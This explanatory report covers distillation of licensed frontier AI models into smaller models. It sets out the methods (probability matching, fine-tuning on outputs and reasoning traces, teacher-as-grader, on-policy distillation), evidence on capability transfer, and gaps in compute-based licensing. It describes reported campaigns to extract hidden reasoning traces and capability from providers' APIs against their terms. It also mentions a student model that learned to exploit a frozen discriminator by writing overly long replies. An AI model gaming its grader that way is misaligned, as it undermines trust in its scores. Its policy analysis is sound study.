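# Distillation of licensed frontier AI models into unlicensed smaller models

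## What is distillation, and what would a licence for a frontier model cover?

In machine learning, distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers have used versions of the technique for about twenty years, mostly to get close to a large model's performance from a small model that costs less to run. It has become relevant to regulation more recently, as several proposals would require developers to obtain a government licence for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A common suggestion is to identify these models by the computing power used to train them. A student can acquire much of its teacher's ability with far less computing power, so it may not need a licence.

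### The basic terms

An output is whatever a model returns in reply to a request, such as a translated paragraph, a block of code, or a mark for an essay. Suppose a company sends a large model 100,000 mathematics problems, stores the replies, and trains a small model to give the same replies to the same problems. The large model is the teacher, the small model is the student, and the stored replies are the training data.

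Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 before giving the answer, 408. A student model that trains on the trace gets the method as well as the answer. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) counts the collection of traces among the most urgent forms of distillation that its members, the large AI developers, want to stop. Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide the full trace from users.

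Customers' software reaches most frontier models through an API, the interface that carries requests to the provider and returns replies. For example, a hospital's records system might send a doctor's notes to an API and receive a summary. The model itself, a file of numbers called weights or parameters, stays on the provider's computers. Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that this file is several terabytes for a leading model. Someone who steals the file has the whole model, but someone who distils the model has only its outputs and must still build and train another model to make use of them.

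Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has then lost control of it. A distiller using an open-weight model as a teacher needs no API, and no provider sees the requests.

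Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand chips running for three months perform about thirty times as many operations as a thousand of the same chips running for one month. Training compute is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

### From compression to training data

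The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The idea is older, and the three Google researchers credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing that one small model could learn what a large group of models had learned. A thesis, *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), traces that work to 2006, when it was called model compression.

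Training several models on the same data and averaging their predictions nearly always improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user costs too much. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained one small model to reproduce the averaged predictions. A model that sorts images gives a probability to every category, including the wrong ones. It may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance it gives to a carrot. These ratios carry information about how the original model generalises that the label "car" lacks.

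Since the probabilities of wrong answers often lie too close to zero to affect training, Hinton and colleagues flattened them. If the teacher's raw score for category *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability for that category is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher *T* brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones count for more. The student trains to match the flattened probabilities at the same high temperature and goes back to a temperature of 1 for use.

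The researchers tested this on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but 74 when it also trained to match the large network's flattened probabilities. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though only after the researchers corrected its bias against that digit with a value they tuned on the test images. They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one. Together, the ten raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. The single distilled model reached 60.8%, which is more than 80% of the gain.

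These models were all narrow classifiers, and the same people owned the teacher and the student and could read every probability, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a rival could extract from a modern chatbot. The result with the missing 3s is still relevant because it shows that a student can learn an ability without direct examples of it in its own training data.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, describes how the term "distillation" spread from matching probabilities to training on pairs of prompts and replies, and on reasoning traces where the distiller can get them. The term also covers using a strong model as a judge. The student writes several answers, the teacher marks them, and training pushes the student towards the answers with better marks, so the student improves without copying any of the teacher's sentences. Toner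 describes the most common current use as a way to make synthetic training data, in which a developer prompts one model and trains a different one on its replies.

This widening allowed more people to distil. The 2015 method of matching probabilities requires access to a model's inner workings, which usually means owning the model or having its weights, whereas any customer with an account can obtain text. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that outside distillers were obtaining complete hidden traces or word-by-word probabilities from closed models. The Frontier Model Forum reports attempts to extract the traces, but this is compatible with his view because an attempt may fail or recover only part of a trace.

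### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which are distilled from larger Gemini models and which customers choose because they are fast and cheap. The Frontier Model Forum treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or when an open model's licence permits it. Academic researchers also train on the outputs of commercial models, and Toner reports that people in the field largely accept this if the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

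Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the teacher's provider has forbidden, generally in the contract that its customers accept. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported large campaigns of it against their models. Providers call it "adversarial distillation" or "distillation attacks", labels that conflate breaking a provider's terms with malicious intent. The Frontier Model Forum's brief attributes the practice to "malicious actors" who want powerful models without safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. But the brief also gives breach of a developer's terms as a common sign of the practice, and a start-up that breaks those terms to build a cheap customer-service assistant has no such aim. The Forum concedes that every method it lists has harmless uses, and a provider can seldom tell from a single request what the customer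 will do with the reply.

A student model can be a public concern even if the provider permitted the distillation. A company that distils its own frontier model needs no other provider's permission, but the smaller model may still be able to do things that a government would have wanted to examine.

### Two meanings of "licence"

A regulatory licence is a public authority's permission to train, deploy or release a model. A model licence is a private document that sets the terms on which a developer lets other people use a model or its weights. Terms of service are similar to a model licence, and are the contract a customer accepts to use a model over the internet.

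The state issues a regulatory licence to a developer, who faces legal penalties for ignoring it. The developer issues a model licence or set of terms to its users, and may enforce, waive or rewrite it as its business requires. The two kinds of licence are independent, so a company could hold a regulatory licence for a model and let anyone distil from it, or forbid all distillation of a model that no authority has reviewed.

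Regulatory licensing of frontier models would work in roughly three steps. First, a licensing threshold would determine which models the authority reviews. The authority would then examine what each model can do, including whether it gives real help to someone attacking a computer network or making a pathogen, and whether its safeguards hold up. If the authority approves the model, it would attach conditions, which might require the developer to watch for misuse, report incidents, guard the weights or return for a new review after a substantial change.

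Training compute is the usual candidate for the threshold because, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out, a regulator can measure it, know it before training starts, and link it to expensive hardware. But the article calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". It proposes also testing for dangerous capabilities, considering how the developer releases the model, and checking for important changes after the main training run. It includes the last check because further training with little compute can change what a model does without pushing it over the threshold. Training an existing small model on a stronger model's outputs is a good example of such further training.

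### How far licensing exists

No international licensing regime for frontier models is in force. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that in September 2026 technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, but such requests are not binding.

The United States has a voluntary scheme that some analysts already regard as licensing. It began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave three agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. It also told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, that threshold rests on classified tests of a model's skill in cyber operations.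 The threshold is therefore based on capability, whereas most licensing proposals start from compute. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and launched it broadly after the administration approved the launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps together make a licensing regime, though none does alone, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. Conner (2026) again calls the arrangement de facto licensing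 in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration on most things, but a commentator at the libertarian Cato Institute also concluded that the voluntary system had resulted in licensing. Still, the arrangement lacks many of the usual features of a licence. Congress has passed no statute for it. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A capability threshold could in principle cover a student model that a compute threshold would miss. But developers cannot check a small model against an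 unpublished threshold, and a voluntary framework depends on them coming forward.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read this as a decision to stay with self-regulation. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the signatories have since agreed to have an external auditor and an internal safety team in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

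The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a true licence by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a "full-on licensing regime" and think it would in effect put the administration's present practice into law. They compare it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act, which would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR would leave testing to independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

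### The gap

Distillation creates a problem for any licence that depends on training compute. A developer trains a large model, crosses the compute threshold and obtains a regulatory licence, whose conditions apply to that training run and the resulting model. The developer then sells access through an API, and another company collects enough outputs to train a smaller model. This second training run stays below the threshold, so it triggers no review or licence conditions, even if the smaller model has some of the capabilities that made the authority want to examine the original. If the provider gave permission, the second company has not broken the licensing rules or the provider's terms, and neither has the developer.

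## How does training on one model's outputs transfer its capabilities?

A company can train a small model on a large one's outputs in several ways. These methods differ in how much access to the large model they require and in how much evidence of that model an inspector could later find in the small one.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Training alters the model's weights so that some tokens become more probable in a given context and others less. In distillation, the teacher model determines these changes, directly or indirectly.

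*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four methods. A distiller can use the teacher to generate synthetic data, clean other data, or grade the student's answers, or can extract the teacher's reasoning traces. The paper argues for American action against Chinese distillers, so it covers what an outsider can do through an API. Two more methods, probability matching and on-policy distillation, work best for someone who has the teacher's weights.

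### Matching the teacher's probabilities

This is the 2015 method of Hinton and colleagues. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from its training target, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Hinton and colleagues combined two losses:

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + (1-\lambda)\big(-\log q^{*}\big)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's probability for option *i* and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the student's, both flattened at the temperature *T*. The student's probability for the correct answer at the ordinary temperature of 1 is *q*\*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is ordinary training on correct answers, and the researchers generally got the best results by giving it much less weight than the first. Flattening shrinks the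 first part's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about *T*², so the formula multiplies that part by *T*² to compensate.

In a language model the options are tokens, and the first part of the loss applies at every position in the text (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). For example, if only three words can follow "The cat slept on the ...", the teacher might give "sofa" a probability of 0.6, "bed" 0.3 and "roof" 0.1. The table compares three possible students, using a temperature of 1 and natural logarithms.

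| Student | sofa | bed | roof | Loss against "sofa" alone | Loss against the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.85 |

If the target is the single word "sofa", A and B tie, although B gives "roof" a higher probability than "bed". C scores best, although it gives "bed" almost no probability. Using the teacher's full distribution as the target ranks the three correctly from one sentence. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the teacher's probabilities to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

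Someone who sees only the teacher's text could estimate the same proportions by requesting the ending several hundred times and counting the results. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. So an API that withholds probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

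This method needs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically has 100,000 or more, but most APIs withhold at least some of these probabilities. According to the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, the company's API gives a token's log-probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers quoted an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though some got the feature to work with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page says that the interface it describes ignores requests for log-probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that such data was widely available in the early days of commercial APIs,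 and that many providers restricted it because outsiders could use it to extract parts of a model.

Comparing two models' probabilities token by token also works only if both models split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually don't. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks this is partly why the method thrives inside a developer's own family of models (*Lecture 7* of his course on post-training).

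A student trained this way should resemble its teacher even in the probabilities it assigns to words it rarely writes. This resemblance is a detailed sign of distillation, but checking for it requires probabilities from both models.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

A distiller who can't see the teacher model's output probabilities can still train on the text it generates. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, treats this as the standard method for anyone with only API access.

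Once the distiller has the teacher's replies to, say, a few hundred thousand programming questions, it filters them, perhaps by running the code and discarding whatever fails. It can also send a hard question several times and keep the best reply. Finally it trains the student on the remaining pairs with the same next-token loss that developers use to train on human text:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

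Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* of the teacher's reply, *y<sub><t</sub>* is everything in the reply before it, and *q* is the student's probability. At each position the student receives the teacher's text so far, and training raises the probability it assigns to the teacher's next token. The loss excludes the prompt's tokens. In the cat example, the student is usually trained on "sofa" and sometimes on "bed", and over many sentences it learns the proportions.

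The datasets are small by the standards of language models. Stanford Alpaca, an early example from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to Lambert's lecture. OpenThoughts 3, an open reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Good prompts are often the scarce part, as Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, since the teacher's replies are easy to get once someone has written the questions.

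This method leaves the clearest traces of the teacher in the student's output, because the loss directly rewards matching the teacher's wording. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GPT-5-Chat's replies shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than did a second student that was also trained against a scoring model, but received lower marks for quality. Copying a teacher's phrasing and acquiring its ability are therefore partly separate. Lambert says some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because next-token training leads a student to reproduce clusters of tokens that recur in its training text. But the internet also contains many chatbot transcripts, so a model might pick up such phrases without being distilled from Claude.

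### Training on reasoning traces

The training procedure for traces is the same, but the text includes the teacher's intermediate steps. In the earlier example of 17 times 24, a student trained on the answer alone has to predict 408 directly from the question, whereas each step of the trace is easy to predict from the one before. The loss covers every step, so a long trace gives the student far more to learn from than an answer of one or two tokens. The student can also reuse the method on other problems.

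An experiment in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) suggests how much a student model gains from seeing a larger model's working. Jiang fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on a larger model's replies to 10,000 prompts, once with the full replies and once with the working removed. The student scored 67.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems after training on the full replies, and 31.4% after training on the shortened ones. Learning from the larger model's working may explain only part of this gap, because the student was already capable and training on bare answers may have taught it to stop writing out its own working. Programming scores hardly changed, probably because a program is itself a set of worked steps and the student still saw the code.

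This method requires the text of the teacher's reasoning trace. Anyone running an open-weight model can see the full trace, but providers of closed models now return only a summary or nothing. As a result, distillers have turned to open teachers, and some have tried to extract hidden traces from closed ones. CNAS considers closed models still vulnerable to such attempts.

A student model probably picks up its teacher's choice of words and also its working habits, such as restating the question or checking an answer twice. Lambert suspects that the students that call themselves Claude trained on Claude's reasoning tokens, and thinks that final answers alone would probably not have led them to use that name.

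### Using the teacher as a grader

Using the teacher as a judge is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Suppose the student writes four answers to a question, and the teacher scores them 3, 5, 5 and 9 out of 10. Only the fourth answer is above the average of 5.5, so the training program makes its tokens more probable and those of the other three less probable. The program then repeats this with new questions and new answers from the updated student.

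Many tasks don't need a teacher model to grade answers, because a program can check a sum or run a test on code. A capable teacher helps where no simple check exists, as in CNAS's example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while keeping all of its features. The teacher may also use a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular question, which makes its grades more consistent.

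Having the teacher model grade the student's answers requires only ordinary text access, but a lot of it, because the student keeps producing new answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude as a reward model, which provides the scores in reinforcement learning, by having it grade answers against rubrics. Lambert doubts that this had much effect. He considers model graders messy and the strongest models too expensive to use at every step, and he thinks DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were more likely a small experiment.

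A distiller can reduce the cost by training its own grader. Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts and trained a second model, the discriminator, to score those replies above the student's. They then trained the student to raise its score. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student. When they froze the discriminator, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and produced very long replies of up to 1,300 tokens.

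A test for copied phrases could miss a student that trained only on the teacher's scores. Such a student may still pick up the teacher's preferences. Lambert describes AI feedback as low in noise but high in bias, and language models tend to rate their own writing more highly when they act as judges. A student trained on thousands of these scores could drift towards the teacher's style without copying its text. In practice, training on scores is often combined with training on replies. Chi and colleagues first fine-tuned their student on GPT-5-Chat's replies for one pass through the data, so it had some direct exposure to the teacher's wording too. A student that skipped this step did worse.

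### Writing tasks and cleaning data

Some uses of a teacher affect the student only through the student's training data. The distiller can ask the teacher to write new exercises, starting from a few examples, or to invent scenarios in which an AI agent must use software tools. The teacher can also remove duplicates, junk pages and solutions with subtle mistakes from existing data. CNAS counts both generating and cleaning data as ways of extracting capability, since better data makes a better student. In the February 2026 Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign" and says it largely consists of this sort of processing, which uses many of the teacher's tokens to get a few good training tokens.

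Any API customer can ask a model to sort and correct text. Many other businesses send similar requests, because this is one of the most common paid uses of models.

A teacher model leaves little trace in the student if it only filters the training data or writes exercises for it. When the teacher chooses which human-written pages to keep, none of its own words enter the data. When it writes exercises that another model or a person answers, its words usually enter as prompts, which the fine-tuning loss leaves out. An inspector could establish the teacher's role from the developer's records, but probably not from the finished model alone.

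### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake that the teacher would never make puts the student in a situation its training didn't cover, which makes further mistakes more likely. In a standard analysis of imitation learning, the total error can in the worst case grow with the square of the answer's length. If the teacher also corrects the student in the situations the student's own output leads to, the error can instead grow in proportion to the length. Lambert cautions that for language models this result is more an analogy than a theorem.

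On-policy distillation supplies that correction. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and assigns a probability to each token that the student chose. The score for the token at position *t* is

$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the teacher's probability, *q* is the student's, and the text *y* is now the student's own. Suppose the student writes that 17 times 4 is 78. If the student gave "78" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is about −6.2, and training makes that token much less likely. An earlier token to which the teacher gave 0.9 and the student 0.6 scores about +0.4. A grader that sees only the final result would give the whole answer one bad mark. This method locates the error.

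In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write. Some APIs return lists of likely tokens, but these cover only the model's own replies, so they are not a substitute. In practice, the distiller needs either the teacher's weights or a service that scores submitted text, and the two models usually need to share a vocabulary. Researchers have developed approximations that do not require this access. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses rubrics derived from the teacher's text to score the student's new answers,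 and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) refines the discriminator approach of Chi and colleagues. Both score each answer as a whole instead of correcting it token by token.

A teacher's corrections can be unreliable even when its weights are available. In one mathematical study that Song and Zheng review, a teacher became less accurate at finishing solutions as the portion the student had already written got longer.

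The full method should again leave its mark in the student's probabilities, particularly for the kinds of text the student tends to write. The training penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but it does not require the student to reproduce the full range of answers the teacher might produce. The student may therefore learn only one of the teacher's several ways of answering, and an inspector who compares the two models over a wide range of replies could underestimate how closely they are related.

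### Why the student must already be capable

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns language, facts and general patterns of reasoning by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. In post-training, developers refine this base model to follow instructions and solve problems. Distillation happens mostly in post-training. OpenThoughts 3 contains 10 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the amount used to pretrain a current model, and too few to teach an untrained network English, chemistry and Python.

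The students in these language-model experiments were therefore pretrained models. Jiang chose a capable one because a realistic distiller would do the same. Thinking Machines applied on-policy distillation to a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts.

Methods that train a student on its own attempts depend especially on the student already having some chance of success. Suppose a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts. It will succeed at least once less than 1% of the time, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. With a one-in-four chance, it will succeed at least once about 90% of the time. On-policy distillation has a similar limit, because the teacher scores the tokens that the student writes. If the student gives the right next step a probability near zero, it will hardly ever write that step or get credit for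 it. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text can introduce steps that the student would not have found, which is why developers usually do it first.

CNAS describes a flywheel in which fine-tuning lets the student solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, which leads to better strategies that the developer can use in the next model's pretraining. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distilled data gives reinforcement learning a useful start but argues that the larger gains come from the student's own attempts. He points out that DeepSeek trained a reasoning model directly from a pretrained base without a teacher's traces, although the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Millidge has an interest in the question because he works at Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, but DeepSeek's experiment supports him on this point, even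 though it still needed the base model.

Distillation can also happen during pretraining. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a student learned from a teacher's probabilities over ordinary web text. This requires access to the probabilities and enough compute to run the teacher over all the text, so it suits a developer with its own large model better than an outsider with an API account. The student must still be pretrained.

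In the same experiments, the strongest teacher did not always produce the best student. With the student's size and training data fixed, a better teacher helped up to a point, beyond which a stronger teacher made the student worse. Lambert similarly reports that builders of open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest available models and have often found that a smaller one teaches better. A distiller may therefore train a better student with a mid-sized open-weight model, which would probably fall below a licensing threshold, than with a licensed frontier model.

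## How much capability does a distilled model gain, and at what cost?

Distillation can close most of the gap between a small model and a much larger teacher on math and programming tests, using data that costs a tiny fraction of what the teacher cost. The gains are smaller on tests that require broad knowledge. Researchers can measure these gains fairly well when they control both models. They have had far less success estimating how much Chinese developers gained by distilling American models, and most of the policy argument depends on that question.

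### From copying style to copying reasoning

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's replies, using datasets of up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone without its accuracy, and on tests of factual knowledge and coding they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. More imitation data didn't help. Using a larger base model helped much more, so the researchers advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of imitating proprietary models.

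One of their results, however, showed that imitation could transfer a narrow skill if the training data concentrated on it. Training on 100,000 of ChatGPT's replies to general requests did not improve a student model's score on a test made of questions that people had typed into Google, but training only on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions raised the score sharply.

DeepSeek reported much larger gains in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, to reason at length before answering. It then fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from R1. For comparison, it trained the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives scores on AIME, a math contest for strong secondary-school students, on 500 other competition problems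 (MATH-500), and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 32 | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Distilled from R1 | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
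| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat a rival trained with reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on AIME, and scored 57.2% to the rival's 40.2% on a programming test. DeepSeek concluded that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from compute-intensive reinforcement learning. This applies only once a strong teacher exists, and DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1, the teacher in this case.

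The smaller students lost some abilities much faster than others. From 32 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, the MATH-500 score fell by about a tenth and the science score by almost half. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, treats this as a general limit. Its author would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models also tend to recall facts less well, probably because a small network has less room to store them.

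Later in January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues published *s1*, which used only 1,000 examples. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and took the reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also forced it to think for longer. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave only 36.7%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, so careful selection made up for most of the missing data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 50.0% means seven more correct answers, but the model also improved on the other two tests.

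Student models in 2025 had three advantages over those in 2023. Their base models were much better. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Gudibande and colleagues used was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, while Qwen2.5, the base for s1 and most of DeepSeek's student models, was trained on 18 trillion. The newer teacher models also produced long written reasoning. Finally, developers concentrated on mathematics and code, where a program can check each solution and discard those that fail.

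A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples activated the ability. If so, some of the apparent transfer from teacher to student is ability that the student already had but rarely used, and the same dataset would improve a weaker student far less. Where the ability came from might matter little to a regulator, since the finished model is equally capable either way.

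### How much compute a teacher saves

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary training. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the quality of its teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student up to a certain amount of student training compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student from it, ordinary training is generally the better choice.

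The saving therefore comes largely from someone having already paid for the teacher. This applies to a company that distils a rival's model, and to a developer that has a large model for other reasons and wants a cheap version. The Apple researchers trained students to match the teacher's probabilities during pretraining and measured how well the students predicted text, so their exact thresholds may not carry over to fine-tuning on a chatbot's replies.

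Epoch AI tried to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saves in finished models. Models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models that had used several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts these estimates because they vary so much between tests, and it suspects that developers tune distilled models for popular benchmarks. It also says the distilled models trained on R1's probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) and DeepSeek's own paper both describe plain fine-tuning on R1's text. An outsider with only text access could therefore have used the same method, provided that the text included R1's reasoning.

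Epoch AI had only rough evidence about performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing replies preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini 56% of the time, although the small model does clearly worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for having a tenth of the compute.

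### Experiments with newer teachers

Providers now hide reasoning traces largely to make their models harder to distil. OpenAI tested how much a full trace helps distillation, using its own models, and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

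The teacher, a model in OpenAI's Astra class, worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers see and the other on the exact traces. Before and after a short round of reinforcement learning, OpenAI tested both copies on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

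| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for students allowed to reason for up to about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, and the student trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%. The other student may have learned to reason at length from the full traces and run out of tokens. OpenAI concluded that hiding traces limits how much capability a distiller can take. The results at long reasoning lengths support this, though OpenAI has a commercial reason to want traces hidden and plans further tests with other students and training methods.

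The table also shows the gains from reinforcement learning after distillation. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, more than twice the 12-point gap between the two students beforehand. But the student trained on full traces stayed ahead, and its lead widened on ExploitBench.

A student can gain a lot without the teacher's full trace. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students to act as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software step by step. They gave each student a record of the teacher's actions with the reasoning left blank. A second part of the training kept the student's way of reasoning close to the original. When allowed to think before acting, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

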